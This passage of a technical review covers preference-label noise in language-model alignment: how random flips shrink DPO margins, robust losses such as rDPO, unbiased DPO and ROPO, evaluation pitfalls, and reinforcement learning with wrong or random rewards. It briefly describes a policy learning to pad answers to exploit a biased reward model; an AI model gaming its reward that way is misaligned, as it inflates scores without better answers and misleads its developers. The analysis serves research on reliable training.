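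A win rate is easier to interpret. A judge model compares the trained policy's answer with a baseline's answer to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy wins. If the baseline is the starting model, a win rate of 50% means no overall change. Wu and Lu used GPT-4 as the judge, and Fu and Xue used the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The result depends on the baseline, and the judge makes systematic errors. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, that adjusts for answer length. A win rate also ignores margins, so a policy that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and much worse on the rest scores 60%.

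Task accuracy is the share of test problems that the policy gets right. Measuring it requires no judge, even when a reward model supplied the training signal, as in the reasoning experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. It does not detect damage that leaves the final answer intact.

Labelling accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model, ensemble or selector labels correctly. It can show that a selector chooses well, but not that its choices improved the policy, because it measures only the training signal. In the padding example, a biased reward model's accuracy rose back towards 100% as the policy began to pad nearly every answer.

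Wolf and colleagues add a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Their concern is that average scores can hide disagreement about the few highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. MMD compares the whole spread of proxy scores with the whole spread of gold scores. They first rescale both sets to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a mere difference in units does not count. They then use a similarity function that equals 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart:

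MMD² = (average similarity of two proxy scores) + (average similarity of two gold scores) − 2 × (average similarity of a proxy score and a gold score)

If the two sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the proxy produces a cluster of very high scores and the gold model does not, those scores are similar to one another but not to the gold scores, so the result is positive.

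MMD compares two collections of scores regardless of which answer received which score. A proxy that gave exactly the gold model's scores, but to the wrong answers, would have an MMD of zero. The rescaling also removes any difference in average score. MMD is therefore useful alongside the gold reward curve but could not replace it.

### Where the results can mislead

**The same model may label the training data and evaluate the policy.** Fu and Xue use the reward model UltraRM-13B to label the new pairs in each round, before flipping some of the labels, and then report its scores for the trained policy as the gold reward. If UltraRM overrates long answers, training makes the answers longer and the reported reward goes up, even if the answers are no better. The win rates from GPT-4.1-nano are safer evidence because they do not depend on UltraRM. Gao, Alon and Metzler have no such independent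 check, since one gold model supplies both the true labels and the win rates.

**Uniform flips differ from real errors.** Gao, Alon and Metzler found that dropping pairs with close scores helped when the noise fell mainly on close pairs, but not when the flips were uniform. Whether a remedy appears to work can therefore depend on the noise the experimenter chose. The flip rate can also be wrong. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels because annotators often disagree about 25% of the time, but that much disagreement implies that each annotator is wrong on only about 15% of pairs. An error rate of 25% is still plausible, because some of the studies they cite found more disagreement.

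**A noise level is hard to interpret without the gaps between scores.** To flip 20% of the labels, Gao, Alon and Metzler needed noise with a standard deviation of 1.55 on the Reddit summaries but only 0.89 on Anthropic's dialogues. They raised the noise in small steps until it produced the flip rate they wanted. Nguyen and colleagues added noise of 0.1 to 0.4 to their reward models' scores without reporting the gaps or the flip rate. Their scores are log-probabilities of whole answers, which add up over every word-piece and can easily differ by several points. With a gap of two points, noise of 0.4 on each score flips the label about once in 5,000 pairs. If they added the noise to the raw scores, their selector may have been tested on very few flipped labels.

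**Many studies run few seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data, and different seeds can give different results. The main results of Nguyen and colleagues come from single runs, which they describe as standard practice for training this expensive. In those runs, an ensemble that keeps the pairs its members agree on beat their selector on MMLU by 68.35% to 68.24%. Over five seeds, the selector came out ahead by 68.32% to 68.07%, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.44 points, but that difference is too small to show which method is better. Coste and colleagues used three seeds for their main PPO comparison and one for the others, while Wolf and colleagues used eight for nearly all of theirs. More seeds do not make up for a small test set. Wu and Lu's selector beats its closest variant on MT-Bench by 58.75% to 57.5%, a difference of one question out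 of 80.

**Supposedly wrong labels may be right.** Zhu and Kang checked 20 answers from a maths dataset whose labels were meant to be entirely wrong, and 8 were correct. Training on such data looks more robust to errors than it is. Flipping human labels causes a related problem, because some were already wrong and the flip corrects them. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% at random produces a true error rate of 35%, and the "clean" comparison still has an error rate of 25%.

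No single design can detect every kind of error. The last row of the table describes a variation that none of the experiments above included.

| Kind of error | Designs that can detect its effects | Designs likely to miss them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh noise on scores | Gaussian noise added at each scoring, with the resulting flip rate reported | A gold model with an unaltered proxy, which repeats its scores exactly |
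| Uniform label flips | Labels flipped at a set rate, with a separate model or an answer key to judge the policy | Off-the-shelf reward models, whose errors are not uniform |
| Pair-dependent flips | Original human labels against corrected ones; Gaussian noise, for errors on close pairs; replay with known labels | Uniform flips |
| Fixed error | A gold model with a small proxy; checkable tasks with a planted error; off-the-shelf reward models with an independent judge; irrelevant metrics in a pool | Random noise applied directly to the policy's training pairs; replay, where the policy cannot shift the answers |
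| Deliberate corruption | Labels altered in one chosen direction, with a gold model or an answer key to measure the result | Random flips at the same rate |

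## Random label errors within one round, and losses that allow for them

The simplest error to analyse is the uniform flip. With unlimited data, its effect on DPO is fairly mild and can be derived exactly in a few steps. DPO does worse with the limited number of labels in real datasets.

### Flips with unlimited data

A flip rate of ε turns a true preference P for answer A over answer B into an observed preference of

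P′ = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

or 74% for a true preference of 90% at ε = 20%. If the policy's margin for A over B is m, DPO's average loss on these labels is

−P′ log σ(m) − (1 − P′) log σ(−m)

The slope of this expression is σ(m) − P′, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = P′, which gives a margin of log(P′ / (1 − P′)). Clean labels would have led to a margin of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, while the noisy labels lead to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, roughly half as large. The margin keeps its sign at any flip rate below 50%, because P′ then stays on the same side of one half as P.

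| True preference for A | Margin without flips | Margin at ε = 20% | Margin at ε = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Label flips shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. At a flip rate of 20%, no margin can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so a policy trained on these labels learns only a small difference between a 90% preference and a unanimous one.

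For close pairs, the margin shrinks to about 1 − 2ε of its noise-free size. Because the margin is β times the gap between the two log ratios, flipping 20% of the labels has about the same effect on these pairs as raising β from 0.1 to 0.17. The policy still learns to prefer the better response but stays nearer to the reference model. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same shrinkage and conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise. Their conclusion holds for the size of the preferences, but the noise does not change their order.

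The derivation treats each pair separately, but a policy has one implicit reward per answer, and flipped preferences no longer fit a single set of scores. If A's reward leads B's by 2.20 and B's leads C's by 2.20, then A's leads C's by 4.39. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the first two leads shrink to 1.05 each, but the third shrinks to 1.34 instead of their sum, 2.09. Training produces compromise scores, which still rank the three answers correctly if every pair comes up equally often.

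### Why limited data makes it worse

Reversing the label on the pair from the DPO example changes its margin from 0.5 to −0.5, which raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97 and the gradient weight from 0.38 to 0.62. A wrong label on this pair therefore has about 1.6 times the gradient weight of a right one, because it contradicts the policy's ranking. At a flip rate of 20%, wrong labels supply 29% of the total weight on pairs with this margin. Their share grows with the margin and reaches one half at 1.39, where the gradients from right and wrong labels cancel.

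With unlimited data, this cancelling happens within each pair. A real dataset usually has only one label per pair, so correct labels on similar pairs have to offset a wrong one. A large model can prevent this by memorising individual labels, as Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that DPO policies do.

Liang and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. Without added label flips, the model's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass through the data to 53.6% after two. With 20% of labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three.

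If each label counts as +1 when it favours A and −1 when it favours B, flipping a fraction ε of labels at random multiplies their average by 1 − 2ε but leaves the spread of individual labels about as large as before. Averaging n labels divides that spread by √n, so matching the precision of clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy ones. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. By this estimate, 100,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped are worth about 4,000 clean ones.

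Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive a similar pattern for training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice. In their model, prompts fall into two clusters, and the right answer to each prompt is one of two words depending on its cluster. They prove that the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate stays below

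1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of examples, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and C is a constant. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 brings this threshold about seven times closer to 50%. Loose clusters push it back down. At a flip rate of exactly 50%, the model must do no better than chance, so with plentiful, well-separated data nearly all of the damage comes in a narrow band just below 50%.

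Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B give the theorem's assumptions some support. The model's internal representations of test statements had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the mean of their cluster. But the theorem covers only ranking two one-word answers, which is much easier than writing a good answer.

### How much damage experiments have found

The 2024 preference-noise study by Gao and colleagues is still the most detailed measurement across flip rates. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that is small and old by current standards, as the policy with β = 0.5. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers randomly grouped into four pairs. They repeated each noise level five to ten times and measured win rates against the starting model.

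Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy beat its starting model at 45% noise but fell behind it at 50%, where the labels were random. The paper's abstract reports only the worst case, that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Liang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) all repeat that figure without saying that it applies only at the top of the noise range. Most estimates of real error rates lie between 20% and 40%, where the losses were smaller.

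Flipping labels uniformly and flipping them mostly on close pairs did about equal harm at the same flip rate. This is a little surprising, because mistakes on close pairs should matter less. The use of win rate as the measure may partly explain it, since win rate counts narrow and large wins equally.

Gao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. Raising β did not help in general, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly worsened results. The filter that helped against noise on close pairs kept only the pairs for which the gold model was at least 80% confident, which discarded more than half the data. The researchers computed that confidence from the gold model's true scores, which no developer has, so its result is a best case.

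Newer experiments use stronger models but fewer noise levels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries, with GPT-5 as the judge. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against the starting model by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by another 8.5 to 10.9 points. Liang and colleagues' results vary more. At a flip rate of 40%, Mistral-7B lost 8 points on a chat benchmark, while Llama-2-7B lost 22 on Reddit summaries.

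Neither group flipped more than 40% of the labels, so neither set out to test the steep part of the curve, but they may have reached it anyway. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20% and 40% would give true error rates of 35% and 45%. In that case, a ten-point rise in true error lowered the win rate of Wang and colleagues' DPO policies by about ten points, well below the 20 to 30 points in the T5 experiments. All these figures describe a single round of training, before the policy's own answers become the next round's data.

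### Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the loss. The oldest way is label smoothing, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trace to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, so that L(−m) is the loss with the label reversed. The smoothed loss is

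(1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m)

Conservative DPO's gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε, which is DPO's weight at margin m minus the flip rate ε. At ε = 0.2, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.39 and is negative beyond it, so no single label, right or wrong, can push the policy past that margin.

Smoothing prevents some memorising, but it shrinks the margin further. With unlimited data, the 74% of labels that favour A count as 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 = 64%. Label errors had already reduced the margin from 2.20 to 1.05, and smoothing reduces it to 0.59.

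Ray Chowdhury and colleagues looked instead for a loss whose average over random flips equals the clean loss. Try a mixture a × L(m) + b × L(−m). A flip swaps the two terms, so the average matches the clean loss at every margin only if

(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0

Solving for a and b gives their rDPO loss (r for "robust"):

[ (1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Apart from the scaling, this loss differs from label smoothing only in that it subtracts the loss for the flipped label instead of adding it. At ε = 0.2, the loss on the worked pair is 0.307 with the right label and 1.141 with the wrong one. The average is 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 = 0.474, which equals the clean loss.

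The price is variance. L(−m) − L(m) always equals m, so under plain DPO a flip changes the loss on this pair by 0.5. Under rDPO it changes the loss by 0.5 / (1 − 2ε), or 0.83. The variance due to flips is

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)²

which is 2.8 times DPO's at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. Those are the same factors as in the count of extra labels, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs about that many more samples than DPO does on clean data. They also note that omitting the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without changing the best policy. But this shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to noise does not improve.

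rDPO is also harder to use on small datasets because its gradient weight, σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), never falls below 0.33 at ε = 0.2. Training therefore keeps increasing the margin on every pair, including mislabeled ones, however well the policy already fits the label. If each pair has only one label, the loss has no minimum, because larger margins always reduce it. The proof avoids this by limiting the size of the policy's parameters. In practice, training has to be stopped after a fixed number of steps instead.

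Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 preference pairs, with true scores from a sentiment classifier. They flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average true reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the same noisy labels, plain DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The conditions favored rDPO because the flips were uniform, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had already removed pairs with similar scores.

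On Anthropic's dialogues, with ε set to 0.1, their Llama-2-7B improved its win rate over the starting model by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with label smoothing. Label smoothing came last in both tests, as its additional shrinkage would suggest.

### Modelling the flip

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered and rejected another loss, which three later methods have adopted in some form. Under uniform flips, a policy with margin m predicts the observed label with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

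−log[ (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) ]

They rejected it because its average over flips is not the clean DPO loss. Its minimum is nevertheless in the right place. It lies where the predicted share of labels matches the observed share, which gives

σ(m) = (P′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For P′ = 0.74 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.9, which restores the full margin of 2.20. Unlike rDPO's loss, this one is bounded below. Its gradient weight also shrinks when the policy strongly disagrees with a label. At a margin of −5, the weight is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for DPO and 1.33 for rDPO.

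The three methods differ mainly in where ε comes from.

Wang and colleagues derive the loss differently, call it unbiased DPO, and tune ε by hand like any other training setting. They also apply the loss to reward models. Their comparison is the broadest recent one, and the table below gives its win rates for Llama-3.2-3B against its starting model. The table also includes IPO and Dr. DPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that penalises deviation from a fixed margin. Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), optimises for worst-case pairs and has a setting for how far to trust each pair.

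| Loss | Dialogues, no added flips | Dialogues, 40% flipped | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

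Unbiased DPO easily beats plain DPO, but its lead over the other robust losses is small, and Dr. DPO is clearly better on heavily flipped summaries. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on data with no added flips to errors already in the data. That can't be the whole explanation for the summaries, because IPO makes no allowance for flips and gains just as much there. The drop from the unflipped to the flipped column is better evidence of robustness. On the summaries, DPO fell 16 points, IPO 17, rDPO and unbiased DPO about 9 each, and Dr. DPO 4.

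With larger models and UltraFeedback, a more varied preference dataset, the gains differed in size. Unbiased DPO raised the win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.3% to 60.6% for Qwen-3-8B. To test reward models, the researchers had the starting policy generate 20 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On Qwen-3-8B, the corrected loss raised the win rate of the chosen answers from 54.3% to 64.6%.

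**An estimate for each annotator.** Cao and colleagues estimate ε during training, with a method they first called LCPO and later renamed RE-PO. Let η be an annotator's reliability, the chance that a label from that person is right, and let p be the probability that the policy gives to the label. The chance that this particular label is right is then

w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

Training uses w as a soft label, weighting the ordinary loss by w and the reversed loss by 1 − w. It then moves each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels. With η = 0.9, the pair in the worked example has w = 0.94 when its label is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. At a margin of −5, w drops to 0.06.

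Cao and colleagues describe this last case as training that turns around towards the true preference. The effect is weaker for DPO, because the net gradient weight is w − p, which stays positive as long as η is above 50%. At a margin of −5 this weight is 0.05, so the label has almost no effect on the policy, but the policy never learns the opposite preference. The procedure is a standard way of maximising the same likelihood as before, with ε = 1 − η.

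In the main experiments, the method improved results for all eight combinations of four existing losses, including DPO and IPO, and two models. Adding it to DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5%, and Llama-3-8B's from 40.8% to 44.1%. Because the datasets did not identify annotators, the method estimated a single reliability for all the labels.

In theory, the estimate reaches the true reliability from any starting value. *RE-PO*, the version published in 2026, states that this requires the policy's probabilities to be perfectly calibrated already and each update to use all the data. In practice, the starting value affected the results. Mistral-7B gained 7 points when η started at 0.9, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points when it started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. In a separate test, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added errors to one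 annotator's copy of a dataset. The estimates closely followed the true reliability of both annotators.

**Predicting ε for each pair.** Xu and colleagues use the same likelihood but predict ε for each pair with a small logistic model, using the features described earlier, such as the lengths of the answers. A pair with a predicted ε of 50% has no influence. Above 50%, the gradient reverses, so the method can learn the opposite of the label. For the worked pair, a predicted ε of 70% changes the weight from DPO's 0.38 to −0.21.

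Training begins with a warm-up that fits the flip model, using what the policy has learned before it memorises many errors. It then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that training produces the correct policy if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preferences are already correct. Neither result guarantees that the two will correct each other when both start out wrong.

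### Discounting or dropping suspicious pairs

Another approach does not estimate a flip rate. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, combines the DPO loss with the term σ(−m), which gets most of the weight. This term is useful because σ(−m) and σ(m) always add up to 1. Its average over flips is

(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m)

Random label flips only rescale the loss term and add a constant, so the best policy is the same at every flip rate below 50%. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* develops the wider family of losses with this property.

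The drawback is that the term pushes the model toward certainty about any majority preference. Its minimum is at an unlimited margin whether the preference is 51% or 99%. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because it leads to softer preferences, which may be fairer to minorities.

The table compares gradient weights, assuming a 20% flip rate for each method that needs one. The ROPO row uses the setting from ROPO's main experiments. The overall size of the weights matters little because the learning rate can compensate for it, so the useful comparison is within each row.

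| Loss | Worked pair, right label (margin 0.5) | Worked pair, flipped label (margin −0.5) | Label the policy strongly rejects (margin −5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| rDPO | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Unbiased DPO | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| ROPO | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

Unbiased DPO and ROPO largely disregard labels that strongly conflict with the policy's current preferences. Some of those labels are wrong, but others are correct and the policy has not learned them yet, and the margin alone is not enough to tell which are which. If the starting model is badly wrong about some topic, these losses will be slow to correct it.

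During training, ROPO also repeatedly drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and trains on the rest. The policy writes new answers to each dropped prompt, and one of them returns to the dataset as the rejected answer, paired with one of the original answers. This assumes that the original answers are better than anything the policy writes, which becomes less likely as the policy improves. The combined loss seems to help find errors. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, about 60% had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with 34% under DPO.

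On Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B trained with ROPO won 79.0% of comparisons without added flips and 75.8% with 40% of labels flipped, while DPO fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. On a chat benchmark, also with 40% flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. This suggests that the loss helped more than the filtering, which Liang and colleagues call the most effective part of the method. In the version published in 2025, they also report that ROPO did better than the alternatives under four more realistic kinds of noise.

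Similar ideas work for reward models. SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, trains on individual ratings instead of pairs. It matches rated answers in the data to the reward model's predictions. Each match carries a penalty that grows with the difference in meaning between the two answers and with the gap between the rating and the predicted score. A rating that clashes with the predictions for similar answers therefore gets a high penalty. The method matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the part with the highest penalties. In a small synthetic example, it excluded every planted error once κ was lowered to 0.6.

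Pan and colleagues report that their method produces better reward models than existing methods on several benchmarks. They also prove a bound on the true error, but it applies only to the data that the method keeps. κ should be close to the share of correct ratings, so choosing it still requires an estimate of the flip rate.

*Two Minds Better Than One*, by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, proposes collaborative reward modelling, which trains two reward models side by side. Each model helps choose the pairs that the other trains on. A model that filters its own data can keep reinforcing its early mistakes, and a second model can catch some of the mistakes that it doesn't share.

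### Whether the assumptions hold

The flip rate is usually unknown and cannot be determined from the labels alone. If 74% of labels favour A, people may prefer A 90% of the time with 20% of labels flipped, or they may prefer it 74% of the time with no flips. DPO with a correction for 20% flips is right in the first case, but in the second it treats real disagreement as label error and overstates the preference for A.

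Small mistakes in the estimated flip rate matter too. Suppose the true preference is 90% and the true flip rate is 20%, so the preference in the noisy labels is 74%. With unlimited data, rDPO and unbiased DPO both train the model toward σ(m) = (0.74 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the developer's guess at the flip rate. A guess of 10% gives a preference of 80%, and a guess of 25% gives 98%. At 30% the formula exceeds 1, so both losses push the margin up without limit.

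Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does not harm unbiased DPO, but they assume that every true preference is certain. That assumption makes an unlimited margin correct, which it is not for questions on which people disagree.

Developers can choose ε by trial, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest, even when the test labels are also noisy. Under uniform flips, a model with true accuracy a agrees with a share (1 − 2ε)a + ε of the noisy labels. At a flip rate of 20%, true accuracies of 80% and 85% become measured accuracies of 68% and 71%, so the better model still scores higher. But this checks only which answer the model ranks first, not whether the margins are the right size.

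Real annotators make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones, so the flip rate is not uniform. Suppose it averages 20% but is zero on clear pairs and 40% on close ones. A correction that assumes 20% everywhere overstates preferences on the clear pairs and understates them on the close ones. A 60% preference with 40% of its labels flipped appears as 52%, and the correction raises it only to 53%. The direction is still right in both cases, so uneven flips distort the strength of preferences more than their order, as long as no type of pair has a flip rate above 50%.

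The assumption that label errors are independent of what the answers say matters most, because no loss with its flip rate set below 50% can restore a preference that the labels have reversed. Suppose 60% of careful readers would prefer a brief answer, but hurried annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. Plain DPO learns a margin of 0.41 in favour of the longer answer. rDPO, unbiased DPO and ROPO amplify the majority preference in the labels. With ε set to 20%, rDPO and unbiased DPO learn a margin of 0.69 in the same wrong direction, and ROPO's main term pushes the preference for the longer answer towards certainty.

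Filtering has a similar weakness. SelectiveRM removes ratings that clash with those of similar answers, but if nearly all annotators overrate long answers, their mistaken ratings agree with one another, and the method may remove the correct ratings instead.

The method of Xu and colleagues can reverse a label, but it cannot represent a preference for the longer answer. Randomizing the answer order does not help with this preference either, because it only removes a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first.

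In iterative DPO, the labels usually come from a reward model, whose fixed errors depend on the answers. A correction designed for annotators' random mistakes can make the policy learn the reward model's errors faster.

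## Whether models can learn from mostly wrong rewards

A program can check the answer to a maths problem or a database query, so experimenters can know exactly which rewards are wrong in these tasks. Some of the strongest claims about noise come from this work, including the claim that a model can improve when most of its rewards are wrong or even random. Whether training with such rewards helps depends mostly on the model, and the apparent size of the gain depends on how the researchers made the wrong rewards and what they compared the result with.

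### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which needs neither a reward model nor preference pairs. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. GRPO then measures each reward against the group's own average:

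advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 answers match the key, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each match gets an advantage of +1.73 and each miss gets −0.58. If every answer matches, or none does, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

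Flipping a preference label always reverses what the policy learns from that pair, but a wrong entry in the answer key can leave many of the rewards correct. Suppose that 2 of the policy's 8 answers to a question are right, 2 share a common mistake and 4 contain other mistakes. If the key lists the common mistake, four rewards are wrong, but the other four answers still correctly get zero. If the key lists a number that the policy never writes, all eight answers get zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. So even if every label in a dataset is wrong, some of the rewards are still right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used the group's most common answer as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of those labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

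Random errors in the checking program are easier to analyse. Suppose it accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, whatever else the answers contain. The average reward gap between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

When both rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the factor by which label flips shrink preferences. Theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, even though the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards and failed to learn with 50% flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

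### Gains from random rewards

The best-known claim comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, improved even when trained with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Rewards based on correct answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points. Wrong labels raised it by 24.1, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for the answer's format alone by 13.8. These spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

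A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the gain has to come from something the model could already do. Researchers disagree about how training brings out that ability.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops pushing a word-piece's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, commonly a fifth. A word-piece with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72%, but it cannot reach the upper limit of 108%. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of likely word-pieces but no increases. Under random rewards the increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, so the net effect is to strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason in the form of computer code, and its answers are more often correct when it does.

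*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from wrong rewards to benchmark contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that it had already seen many of them. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also found that the official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of untuned Qwen models, so part of the apparent gain may be recovery from a bad starting format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), after comparing the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results.

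Contamination probably does not fully explain why spurious rewards can help. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that these rewards can also help in settings without contamination. They found that clipping makes the policy more confident, but that greater confidence alone does not improve it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem. Adding the instruction sharply changed the results in an OLMo-2 model, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction apparently draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

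These results show that improvement after training on noisy labels is weak evidence that the labels were good enough. A better test compares that improvement with the results of training on clean labels and of training on a reward that carries no information about the answer. None of these results shows that the models learned any new mathematics from the rewards.

### Two studies of wrong answer keys

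Two studies from 2026 made wrong labels from models' own mistakes and came to conclusions that sound opposed.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles. To corrupt a label, they sampled 96 answers to the problem from the model and replaced the correct answer with the most common wrong one. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models trained on maths and science kept their gains at 70%, and an appendix reports that they still generalised with almost all labels corrupted. Llama models, and Qwen models trained on the graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more of the labels were replaced.

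The Llama models struggled even though they could fit the labels. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost identically at every level of corruption, so it was learning the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. With clean labels and only eight training problems, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps but gained far more on new problems. Rahman and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. In maths, it found that Llama's reasoning did so much less often, even when the answer was correct, which suggests memorising.

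They then tried to repair a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model before reinforcement learning by training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. With 70% of labels wrong, this version improved clearly on new problems. At the same noise level, a version trained only on worked solutions did not improve meaningfully, and the standard chat version stayed flat or declined. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is the best evidence that tolerance of wrong labels depends on what the model has learned beforehand.

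Zhu and Kang found correct answers in the wrong-label dataset of Shao and colleagues, so they cleaned it. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a checking program and a GPT-5 judge to find supposedly wrong labels that matched one. Removing these cut the dataset by 16.4%, to 12,769 problems. In their first sample, 8 of 20 labels had been correct, but a final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes by the judge, so the higher share in the small sample was probably due to chance.

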